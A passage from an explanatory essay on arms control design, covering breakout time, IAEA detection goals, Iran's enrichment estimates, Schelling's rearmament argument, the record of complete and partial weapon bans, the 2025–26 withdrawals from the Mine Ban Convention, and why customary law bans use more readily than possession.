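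| Large missiles and warships | Construction and deployment | Satellites or spies can count them | Stored warheads and spare missiles |
| Anti-satellite missiles | Destructive tests | Radars can track the debris | Untested missiles and tests that hit nothing |
| Drones and cyber weapons | Use | Military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart | Preparations, and sometimes the attacker's identity |

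The entries for biological and cyber weapons are the least satisfactory. Use is the easiest activity to monitor for these weapons only because anything earlier is so difficult to monitor. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless suggest that states should try to manage behaviour instead of capabilities for technologies in the hardest group, which they expect to include artificial intelligence. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

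States can sometimes make an early ban easier to monitor by widening it to cover civilian versions of the technology. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a ban on all motor vehicles between the world wars. Inspectors would not have had to tell an army lorry from a commercial one, and spies might have been able to monitor the ban without inspections. But every country would have had to give up motor transport.

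## Breakout: how quickly a state can leave each kind of limit

Detecting a breach helps only if other governments still have time to act on it. How much time they have depends on breakout time, which is the sum of the steps that remain between what a treaty allows and a force the state could use. A limit gives enough warning only if

B > D + R

where B is breakout time, D is the time others take to detect the move, and R is the time they take to respond.

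R can be long. Coe and Vaynman include invasion, limited strikes, covert action, sanctions and a matching arms build-up among the possible responses, and most of these take months to prepare or take effect. Governments may also be slow to accept the evidence. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) cites the former weapons inspector David Kay, who noted that leaders sometimes avoid finding a violation because they would then have to act. Kay's examples include the Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. A Brookings paper (2012) suggests that any treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should contain clear rules on how major powers might rearm after a violation. Such rules might save some of the time governments would otherwise spend arguing.

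### A worked example

Suppose a weapon takes 24 months to develop, 12 months to produce in useful numbers and 3 months to deploy. Other states need 4 months to detect a breach and 6 months to respond, or 10 months in all. The possession ban in this example allows states to design and test the weapon.

| Invented example | Most a state may lawfully have | Steps left | Breakout time | Margin after 10 months |
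|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ban | Deployed weapons | The order to fire | About 0 | −10 months |
| Deployment limit | Finished weapons in storage | Deployment | 3 months | −7 months |
| Possession ban | A tested design | Production, deployment | 12 + 3 = 15 months | +5 months |
| Development ban | Research results | Development, production, deployment | 24 + 12 + 3 = 39 months | +29 months |

The earlier a ban applies, the more steps remain and the longer breakout takes. But the extra time gives other states more warning only if they can detect the early steps. The 29-month margin assumes that they can detect development as quickly as production, which is often untrue. If they notice nothing until month 28, when the factory has been running for 4 months, they complete their response in month 34. The state would have its force in month 39, so the margin is only 5 months, the same as under the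 possession ban.

A development ban also does less to slow a state that has already built the weapon. The government can destroy its stock and blueprints, but its engineers will remember much of what they learned. In the example, such a state might break out in little more than 15 months.

Adding up the time for each step gives the right total only if each step has to wait for the one before it. A government in a hurry could build launchers and train crews while its engineers were still testing the design. Breakout time also depends on the size of the force. Mian and colleagues quote a 1997 US National Academy of Sciences report on how fast states could rearm after eliminating all nuclear warheads. The report estimated that the nuclear powers, and probably a dozen or more other countries, could make a dozen simple bombs in as little as a few months. A hundred modern thermonuclear warheads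 might take several years, even for a state that had prepared.

### When civilian industry has already done the work

The advantage of an early ban can disappear if civilian industry already carries out most of the steps. Suppose companies make nearly everything the imaginary weapon needs, so that development now takes 3 months, production 2 months and deployment 1 month.

| Rule | Breakout time without such an industry | Breakout time with it | Margin with it |
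|---|---|---|---|
| Use ban | About 0 | About 0 | −10 months |
| Deployment limit | 3 months | 1 month | −9 months |
| Possession ban | 15 months | 3 months | −7 months |
| Development ban | 39 months | 6 months | −4 months |

When civilian industry already supplies most of what a weapon requires, even a ban on development gives too little warning. Chemical factories posed this problem for the League of Nations in the 1920s, and data centres built for commercial AI may raise it again. Negotiators could restrict the civilian industry as well, which costs more, or they could restrict a military step that civilian industry does not perform, such as filling gas shells.

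### How nuclear inspectors measure the time available

The IAEA has to decide how much missing nuclear material matters and how soon its inspectors should notice. It measures the amount in "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in processing.

The agency also estimates conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The longstanding goals for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion roughly follow these estimates.

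| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Their pure compounds, or unused fuel containing them | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA deliberately sets conversion time close to a worst case. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb, and it leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors may accept longer detection times in a country where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or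 activities.

Inspectors may meet these goals and still detect a diversion too late for other states to respond. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could turn it into weapon parts about three weeks before the next one. A competent designer may also need only about 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the official amount. For metal and pure compounds, inspections deter a state mainly because it knows it will be caught, not because others could stop it in time. The remedy is to keep such material out of national control or to limit each state to very little of it.

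### Iran and the one-year aim

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited its low-enriched uranium to lengthen the time it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that this would have taken two to three months before the agreement, and they wanted it to take at least a year. Inspectors with daily access to the enrichment plants would probably notice a breakout within weeks, which would leave most of the year for diplomacy, sanctions or force.

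The official calculations were largely secret, but a rough version is easy to reproduce. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Making one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units. The agreement let Iran keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, which would save about 900 units if Iran used it as a starting point. Iran could also run 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, each doing roughly 0.9 units a year. Breakout would therefore take

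(5,000 − 900) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 0.9 years, or about 11 months.

Small changes in the assumptions move the one-year estimate of Iran's breakout time by a month or two in either direction. The largest dispute was over how quickly Iran could reinstall its stored centrifuges. Some outside analysts thought it could bring back about a thousand advanced machines and break out in about seven months. Others considered the one-year estimate too pessimistic because it covered only the time needed to produce the uranium. Iran would still have had to build a bomb, which might have taken several more months, and a missile warhead would have taken longer.

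Critics also pointed out that the calculation covered only declared plants. If Iran had built a secret plant, other countries might not have known that a breakout had started. The limits were temporary too. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time might fall almost to zero after about thirteen years, as restrictions on advanced centrifuges ended.

Iran's breakout time fell well before the limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement were due to expire. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In 2021 Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could probably produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb in less than a week, but was almost certainly not building one.

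Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapon grade. Enriching enough of it for one bomb the rest of the way takes only about 60 separative work units. A hidden hall of 170 advanced centrifuges, each doing about five units a year, could finish in under four weeks. Iran had enough 60 per cent uranium for about ten bombs.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Reuters reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors had been visiting. This has probably made breakout slower, but nobody outside Iran can now reliably estimate how long it would take. An estimate would require knowing where the enriched uranium is and how many centrifuges survive, and inspectors have not been back to any of the bombed sites. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections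 could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

The bombing may have increased B, but it also increased D, perhaps by more. Even before the bombing, a very short breakout time carried its own danger, because governments that expect to have no time to respond to a breakout may attack before one begins. Israel justified its attack partly by how close it thought Iran was to a bomb.

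### Schelling's race to rearm

If the world abolished nuclear weapons, it would face the problem of breakout everywhere at once. The economist Thomas Schelling examined this problem in a 1962 article, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*. He returned to the argument in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), after President Obama had made abolition an American goal.

Schelling explains what it means to "have" the bomb by comparison with Switzerland, which does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. He argues that a country's nuclear strength is best described by a schedule of how many weapons it could make, and by when. Disarmament can change this schedule but cannot remove it. The United States, starting from nothing, took about five years to build its first two weapons, while a former nuclear power might need a few weeks.

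If a major war breaks out or seems about to, each government has to assume that its enemies will start rebuilding their weapons, so each starts rebuilding its own. The first to finish could use its few bombs to destroy the other side's laboratories and factories, or threaten to do so unless the other side stopped, and could call either course self-defence. Schelling expects governments to prepare for this in peacetime with rapid mobilisation plans and lists of targets, so that any crisis could become a nuclear crisis.

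A small lead matters more in a world without nuclear weapons than among large arsenals. If two countries each have 1,500 warheads and one secretly adds 20, its advantage is about 1.3 per cent, and the other can still retaliate. If both have none and one secretly builds 20, it has a monopoly. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn concluded that complete disarmament depends almost entirely on nobody cheating at all. Thomas Schelling, another Cold War strategist, thought cheating would be easy, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer of a household refrigerator.

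Schelling's argument is stronger on the incentive to start rebuilding than on what would happen next. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that a crisis would not automatically turn nuclear, and that a rival's rebuilding would alarm governments less than Schelling supposed. Schelling's article partly supports this reply. It lists wars in which one side had nuclear weapons but did not use them, including several against opponents with none. Governments that held back with a complete arsenal might also hold back with a dozen bombs. But none of those nuclear powers faced an enemy racing to build its own bomb. The political scientist Harald Müller objects more generally that Schelling treats lessons from past deterrence as a reliable guide to a very different future.

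### Can the ability to rebuild deter?

Some advocates of disarmament accept that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons will survive, and want to use it to deter cheating. If every former nuclear power could rebuild, a state that cheated would gain only a brief advantage and so might not try. Ford traces the idea to an American government report of March 1946, which proposed an international authority to own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The authority could not have defended a plant against the host country's army. The report therefore recommended spreading the plants among the main powers, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others could do the same.

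In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposed that states have no nuclear weapons but keep themselves in an agreed state of readiness to make them, so that "factory would deter factory". Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons kept the peace, answered that only a factory's products can deter, not the factory itself. He also worried that an aggressor might, for example, seize a city before its victim had rearmed, then dare the victim to start a nuclear war to get it back.

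Suppose two rivals have both given up the imaginary weapon but kept a tested design, so that each needs 15 months to rebuild. One begins in secret. The other notices after 4 months and starts immediately. The cheat has its weapons in month 15 and its rival in month 19, a monopoly of 4 months, or longer if the rival hesitates. If both needed 30 months, the monopoly would still last 4 months. When the rival responds by rearming, lengthening both sides' breakout time equally does not reduce the cheat's lead, which depends on how quickly the rival detects the breach and how their building speeds compare.

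Longer breakout times help if other states would respond with sanctions or force. Mian and colleagues suggest banning plutonium and highly enriched uranium for all purposes, including civilian ones. In 2017 the world had about 1,350 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 510 tonnes of separated plutonium. Without such stocks, a state would first have to make tens or hundreds of kilograms of material, which would take time, and other states might detect the work.

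The rival's ability to rebuild also has to survive while the other state has a monopoly. Ford points out that an attacker could paralyse it by destroying any one of several parts, such as the factories, the stores of material, the missiles or the transport between them. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz think that deep tunnels could protect these facilities. Ford doubts this is enough, because the whole system has to work after an attack, and it is much harder to hide than a submarine. Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on such "virtual" arsenals, thought it highly unlikely that states would plan to fire their weapons as soon as they had assembled them. He may be right, but a rival's survival would depend on that prediction.

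Some states want nuclear weapons for reasons other than deterring nuclear weapons. A country that fears a neighbour's much larger army may prefer both countries having the bomb to neither having it. The neighbour's ability to rebuild its nuclear weapons would not deter such a country from building its own.

The evidence from countries that could build a bomb but have not is mixed. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the American secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to repeat the promise to defend Japan. Ford takes this as a sign that Japan gained some security from being able to build nuclear weapons. Iran was also close to being able to build a bomb in 2025, but this gave its enemies a reason to act while they still could, and they bombed it. Japan's ability worked by making an ally more attentive, but Schell's scheme would have to work between enemies, so Iran is the more relevant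 case. It is an imperfect one because both of its attackers already had nuclear weapons.

The ability to rebuild therefore seems a useful supplement to inspections but a poor substitute for them. The United States already uses it this way. In its 2010 review of nuclear forces, it planned to keep fewer spare warheads as it improved its ability to make new ones. Keeping fewer spares lengthens American breakout time, because loading a spare warhead onto a missile is much faster than building a new one.

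### Why a use ban can be steady with no breakout time

A state can break a ban on use almost immediately. Its weapons may already be loaded and its crews trained, so it needs only to give the order. No inspector could give useful warning of that order, and the breakout time can hardly ever exceed the time needed to detect the breach and respond.

The victim may not need such warning if it has weapons of its own. It would detect an attack almost immediately, so D is close to zero, and with stocks ready it can reply within hours or days, so R is small too. The attacker gains surprise but not a long monopoly. In this respect the two sides are safer than two disarmed rivals, who might have to wait months for a deterrent. Waltz made the same comparison for nuclear weapons. He argued that forces able to survive a first strike remove the temptation to move first, and that virtual arsenals would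 bring it back.

The threat of retaliation helps to explain how Britain and Germany could observe a ban on using gas while holding tens of thousands of tons of it. Retained stocks help to sustain such a ban only if both sides have them and enough of the victim's would survive a first attack. Ethiopia had no gas when Italy attacked. Gas shells in scattered depots were fairly safe from a gas attack, but a nuclear strike can destroy the missiles and bombers needed to retaliate.

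A ban on the use of nuclear weapons would depend heavily on how each side based its forces. In *A Proposal for a Ban on the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Halperin (1961) treated a ban's effects on stability and on local wars as separate military questions. Two countries with missiles hidden at sea could break the ban in minutes but would have little reason to. If they relied instead on a few exposed bombers, each would have cause to fear that the other would strike first.

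## Why states keep or break each kind of ban

Fear of retaliation can keep armed rivals from breaking a ban on use, but most parties to arms control treaties have no rival ready to retaliate with the same weapon. Some comply because they fear inspectors and penalties, or because they have little use for the weapon. Soldiers and voters may also think the weapon is shameful, which scholars call stigma. And a country that has destroyed its stocks and disbanded the units that used them cannot quickly rebuild what it gave up. Different treaty designs rely on these factors to different degrees.

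| Design | What mainly keeps parties compliant | When this is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Use ban | Fear of retaliation in kind; stigma | The victim cannot reply |
| Emplacement ban | Low military value in that place | A state finds a use for the weapon there |
| Deployment limit | Monitoring, and the other side's ability to match a build-up | A third country arms outside the treaty |
| Development or possession ban with inspectors | Penalties; stigma; loss of stocks and units | Other states will not punish a cheat |
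| Development or possession ban without inspectors | Stigma; low military value; loss of stocks and units | A threatened party decides it needs the weapon |

### Reciprocity and stigma

Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in wartime far more than law or foreign disapproval does. They give an example of restraint that did not need a treaty. In the First World War, some German soldiers carried a bayonet with a saw edge for cutting wood, which reportedly caused terrible wounds. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners found with one.

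Reprisals work differently in a treaty with many members than in one between two rivals. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, distinguish specific reciprocity, in which two states each show restraint in return for the other's, from diffuse reciprocity, in which many states accept a general standard. If one of two rivals cheats, the other can match the breach or withdraw, though either response may end the agreement. In a large treaty, matching a breach is usually pointless; when Syria used nerve gas, for example, Denmark would have gained nothing by making its own.

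This makes large treaties harder to enforce but also harder to destroy. Egel and Vaynman point out that Syria's chemical attacks did not lead to widespread violations, and that North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not start a rush for nuclear weapons. They credit public exposure and serious efforts at enforcement, although most other parties had never wanted chemical weapons.

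The stigma against a weapon depends on more than the suffering it causes. Scharre and Lamberth note that nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, yet the states that have them keep them because no other weapon does the same job. Police forces and hunters use expanding bullets, which stop a target more reliably than ordinary bullets and are less likely to pass through and hit someone else. Armies have mostly avoided them since an 1899 declaration banned their use in war. Low military value cannot fully explain that restraint, since expanding bullets work well, though armies lose little by using ordinary ones.

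### The historical survey

Scharre and Lamberth's survey has 44 entries, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They count an attempt at arms control as successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used, even if there were a few violations or it later collapsed. They call the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful" despite the Soviet programme, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles successful during the Cold War. These judgements are reasonable, but another historian could reach different ones because they set no threshold for how much restraint is enough.

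The survey's main finding about design is that complete bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Four entries are wartime rules that separated lawful targets from unlawful ones. They covered the bombing of undefended cities, submarine attacks on merchant ships, landmines near civilians, and incendiary weapons near civilians. The survey classes the first three as failures and the rule on incendiaries as mixed.

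Thomas Schelling's explanation is that enemies who cannot negotiate need a line both would recognise without discussion, which he called a focal point. "No gas" is such a line, while "some gas" leaves each side to decide how much, where and against whom, and they may decide differently. A complete ban is also easier for a government to impose on its own forces. It can keep gas shells in a guarded depot, but a limit on bombing targets depends on each bomber crew's judgement of whether the building below is a factory.

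Complete bans have failed too. Popes condemned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, and within decades it was in widespread use. The 1899 declaration on gas shells collapsed in the First World War. The popes protected only Christians and the declaration covered only projectiles, so both bans could be called partial. But if we reclassify bans as partial after they fail, a finding about complete bans becomes hard to test.

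### Submarines and bombers

Under the traditional law of war at sea, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship and take care of the crew before sinking it. A cruiser could do this, but a submarine had no room for the crew and had to surface, where the merchant ship could ram it or sink it with a small gun.

German submarines mostly obeyed these rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In 1915 Germany began sinking ships without warning around the British Isles. It limited these attacks for a time after American protests, then declared unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917.

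Governments nevertheless wrote the old rules into the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol in 1936. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered German submarines to obey them. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship, including those that used their radios when stopped, since a radio call could bring British warships. The US Navy ignored the rules from the start of its war with Japan, ordering unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

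The rules on bombing were no easier to follow. A 1923 draft code forbade bombing meant to terrorise civilians and required aircrews to hold off if they could not hit a military target without bombing civilians indiscriminately. But they could bomb a town near the front line if its military importance justified the danger to civilians. Governments never adopted the code. When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed.

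Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the law protected only undefended cities. Poland could do little in reply. Hitler was much more careful with Britain, which had bombers. He initially forbade air attacks on the British navy unless Britain attacked first. After German aircraft bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, Britain began to bomb railways, oil plants and factories in Germany, but its bombers were so inaccurate that they often hit the surrounding city. On 24 August, several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz.

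Scharre and Lamberth conclude that each government bombed cities because it thought it was retaliating, not because it had suddenly decided that doing so was in its interest. Fear of retaliation had helped to prevent the use of gas in the same war. But the limits on bombing were so unclear that one side took an accident for a deliberate breach, and the other saw the retaliation as a new breach.

### Do complete bans work, or do states ban what they can spare?

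Gas and bombers are hard to compare because a complete ban on bombers was never likely. Every major air force wanted them for attacks on troops, ships and factories. Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington Conference of 1921–22, but France and other countries refused. Abolition would have suited Britain, which had a very large surface fleet and depended on merchant shipping.

As with the treaties on space and the seabed, governments tend to ban weapons they can do without and exempt those they want, which they are then more likely to use. Differences between the weapons may therefore explain some of the difference in how well complete bans and partial rules hold. Scharre and Lamberth call military value the most important influence on whether states want arms control. But their survey does not measure military value separately for each weapon, so it cannot show how much the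 design of a ban adds.

Anti-personnel landmines are a better comparison because states have tried both designs on the same weapon. A 1980 protocol allowed mines but restricted their use near civilians, for example by requiring fences or warning signs in some places. Many armies ignored it, and some laid mines deliberately to hurt civilians. Scharre and Lamberth cite an estimate that more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. The complete ban of 1997 had a much better record among its parties. This suggests that the simpler rule helped, but the comparison is imperfect because the governments most attached to mines did not join.

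### Mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 forbids its parties to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use anti-personnel mines. Each party has four years to destroy its stock but may keep a small number of mines for training and research. The treaty has no inspectorate, but parties must report on their stocks and their progress in destroying them. It allows anti-vehicle mines, including some with devices that can kill a person who tries to move them.

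Campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated the landmine ban outside the usual forum, where every state could block a decision. Only 14 countries in that forum had supported a ban in 1995, but 122 signed one two years later. *Landmine Monitor* (2025), the campaign's annual report, records that 94 parties had destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine had missed their deadlines of 2008 and 2010, respectively, and still held stocks.

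Destroying stocks of a weapon removes the temptation to use it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states might have found it easier to refrain from gas, submarine warfare and the bombing of cities if they had not already had the weapons when they entered their wars. But the largest military powers kept their landmines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and all 12 countries that the Landmine Monitor lists as producers are outside it.

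The stigma created by a ban can evidently change the policy of a state that never joined it, but a new government can reverse that change with a memo. Influenced by the mine ban, the United States promised in 2014 not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. Later presidents dropped and restored limits of this kind. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let commanders use mines without geographic restriction, provided the mines disable themselves after a time.

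The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 follows the same model. Its parties have destroyed about 1.5 million cluster munitions, which held almost 180 million submunitions. As of 2022, Scharre and Lamberth knew of no party that had used them. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine did not join. Russia has used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine, and in 2023 the United States began supplying them to Ukrainian forces. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025, the first country to do so, because it wanted the weapons available for defence against Russia.

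The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids parties to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another country station them on their territory. It took effect in January 2021 and has more than seventy parties. No NATO member has joined, and neither has any of the nine nuclear-armed states, so no country has destroyed a warhead because of it.

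The parties to the nuclear ban have found it easy to comply because they had no nuclear weapons when they joined, and nearly all had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any. Supporters hope that the ban will stigmatise the weapons and eventually change opinion in the countries that own them. The American experience with mines gives them some encouragement, but the United States sacrificed far less by giving up most mines than it would by giving up its nuclear weapons.

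### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five countries that border Russia have left the Mine Ban Convention. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gives the dates they filed their withdrawal notices, which took effect six months later.

| Country | Notice of withdrawal | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
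| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five cited the threat from Russia, which had used mines extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion. In its notice, circulated by the United Nations (2025), Poland called the convention a vital instrument of disarmament but argued that an enemy could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". The convention forbids mines "under any circumstances", so Poland could not have used them even if Russia had mined Polish soil first. By contrast, a state that had reserved the right to retaliate under the Geneva Protocol could answer a gas attack with gas.

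At least 22 other parties, the International Committee of the Red Cross and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern about the withdrawals. At the parties' meeting in December 2025, some governments said mines have no military use that could justify the harm they do to people. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered the word "regret" in the meeting's final report too weak. Amnesty International criticised the European Union, which pays for mine clearance abroad, for refusing to condemn its own members (*The ghost of a century past. Anti-personnel mines are back in Europe*).

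The critics are right about the harm, but the claim that mines are useless is hard to defend. Russian minefields did much to slow Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. But those fields also contained many anti-tank mines, which the convention allows, so they do not show how much a defender gains by adding anti-personnel mines. Norway also borders Russia and has chosen to stay in the convention.

Finland, Lithuania and Poland all planned to produce mines after leaving the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. Poland had declared a stock of 16,957 anti-personnel mines in 2013 and destroyed it by April 2016, according to the Convention's *Poland*. Its state-owned manufacturer, Belma, now expects to supply up to five or six million mines of various kinds for the country's eastern defences. Polskie Radio reported in 2025 that Belma was making about 100,000 mines a year and could raise this to 1.2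 million the following year. Poland was still a party then, so these were presumably anti-tank mines. Because the Convention exempts anti-vehicle mines, Poland had kept a working mine industry, which made it much easier to start producing the banned kind again.

On the day Poland left, its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the country would soon be able to mine its eastern border in 48 hours (Polskie Radio). The government planned to use both anti-personnel and anti-tank mines there, according to Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026).

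The convention still had 162 parties in November 2026, because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had recently joined (MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026)). Mines and other explosives left behind by war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The withdrawals can hardly have contributed, because none took effect until the last days of 2025. Myanmar and Syria, which had the most casualties, had never joined the convention.

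### Leaving before a war, or breaking the rule during one

A state that expects to need a forbidden weapon has good reason to leave a possession ban early, because it cannot lawfully build a stock or train its troops to use the weapon while it remains a party. The Mine Ban Convention adds another reason, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the war is over.

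This rule applied to Ukraine, which announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention for the rest of its war with Russia. The other parties replied that the convention does not allow suspension. By then the United States had announced two shipments of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and the Landmine Monitor had found growing signs that Ukrainian forces were using such mines, though it could not say on what scale. It also cited social media evidence that companies and individuals in Ukraine were making them.

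A state under a use ban already has its weapons and gains little by withdrawing in peacetime. Withdrawal would alarm its enemies and might free them to use the weapon first. No state has ever withdrawn from the Geneva Protocol, but Italy and Iraq both broke it in wartime. States have more often abandoned limits on possession or deployment before a war. Japan announced in the mid-1930s that it would let the naval treaties expire, and the United States withdrew from its treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles while at peace with Russia.

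The pattern has important exceptions. Ukraine apparently broke a possession ban during a war, and the Soviet Union broke one in peacetime without withdrawing from it. Secrecy probably explains much of the difference between states that cheat and states that withdraw. The Soviet government could hide a huge weapons programme from its own citizens, whereas Poland could hardly have hidden the production of millions of mines from its parliament and press. Governments that would struggle to cheat in secret therefore seem more likely to withdraw openly from a possession ban.

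A country that openly withdraws from a treaty at least gives others some warning. Poland's neighbours had six months to respond before it could lawfully make anti-personnel mines. Iranian soldiers had no such notice when Iraq broke the Geneva Protocol, and learned of it when the gas reached them.

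## Why use bans bind all states and possession bans bind only treaty parties

Poland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines by giving six months' notice. Customary international law has no withdrawal clause, and it binds even states that never signed a treaty. Lawyers broadly agree that customary law forbids every state to use chemical or biological weapons, but far fewer think it forbids every state to possess them.

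### How custom forms

A customary rule needs two elements, which Serbin (2025) describes in *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition* as a general practice among states and the acceptance of that practice as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, and it separates law from habit. No state put weapons in orbit before 1957, but this created no rule because no state was able to do so.

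Lawyers look for *opinio juris* in official statements, votes, military manuals, protests and even excuses. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* that a state confirms a rule if it breaks it but defends itself by claiming an exception. A breach therefore weakens a customary rule much less if the offender lies about it than if the offender claims a right to do it.

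In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja. The Geneva Protocol did not clearly apply, because the victims were Iraq's own citizens. Many governments still condemned Iraq's gas attacks on Kurds, and Iraq denied the charge rather than argue that a government may gas rebels. In 1995 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded from such reactions that a "general consensus" had emerged against using chemical weapons in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

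A state can stay outside a new customary rule as a "persistent objector" if it objects clearly and publicly while the rule is forming and keeps objecting afterwards. Serbin thinks North Korea cannot claim this status for chemical weapons, because its state media have accused South Korea and the United States of breaking international law by holding or using them.

The Geneva Protocol's drafters hoped its ban would become customary law, and wrote in the preamble that it should be "universally accepted as a part of International Law". According to a history of the Protocol hosted by NTI, the United States believed by 1943 that this had happened, at least for first use, though it had not yet ratified the Protocol. Many parties had reserved the right to retaliate, so customary law at that time probably banned only first use. Serbin finds broad agreement today that it bans all use, including retaliation.

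States agreed on the core of the rule before they agreed on its exact scope. In 1969 the UN General Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, that using any chemical or biological agent in war violated international law. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against. The United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and argued that the Protocol did not cover them, but it did not claim a right to use nerve gas first.

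### Why use produces custom more easily than possession

A gas attack produces evidence of what states think the law is, because the victims' government has every reason to protest, other governments must decide whether to condemn the attack, and the attacker must deny or defend it. A stock of gas shells in a bunker produces very little such evidence. Other governments may not know about it, so their silence does not mean that they accept it. Nor does the owner's silence show that it considers the stock illegal.

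Older, more general rules also restrict the use of weapons. In an opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) named two central principles of the laws of war. States must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets, and they must not cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. The Court held that such fundamental rules bind all states, whether or not they have ratified the treaties that contain them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, from the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, says that both rules also apply in civil wars.

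A government that wants a customary ban on using germ weapons can argue that it is applying the old rule protecting civilians to a new weapon, because nobody can keep an epidemic away from them. It cannot make the same argument about a stockpile, because the rule concerns what a weapon does to people, and a stored weapon has not harmed anyone. Borrie and colleagues find no basis in international law for treating possession as a violation merely because the owner could use the weapon illegally. Similarly, in national law, owning a gun or a drug is a crime only where a statute makes it one.

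Sovereignty makes a customary ban on possession even harder to establish. In the Nicaragua case, the United States complained that Nicaragua had built an excessively large army. The judges answered that international law does not limit a state's armaments unless that state has accepted a limit, "by treaty or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" leave some room for custom, but anyone who claims that custom bans an arsenal has to prove it.

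Nuclear testing suggests that the important difference between use and possession is how visible and harmful they are. Borrie and colleagues think a customary ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and under water has probably formed, although testing is part of development. These tests resemble use in that other countries can detect them, their fallout crosses borders, and governments whose people were exposed protested loudly. Borrie and colleagues do not extend the customary ban to underground tests, which do much less harm abroad.

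### What the Red Cross study found

The most influential attempt to write down the customary laws of war is a 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which contains 161 rules and several thousand pages of supporting evidence. Henckaerts, who led the project, introduced the results in *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (2005). The ICRC's *Twenty years on* (2025) calls the method inductive, meaning that the researchers derived the rules from state practice they had collected around the world.

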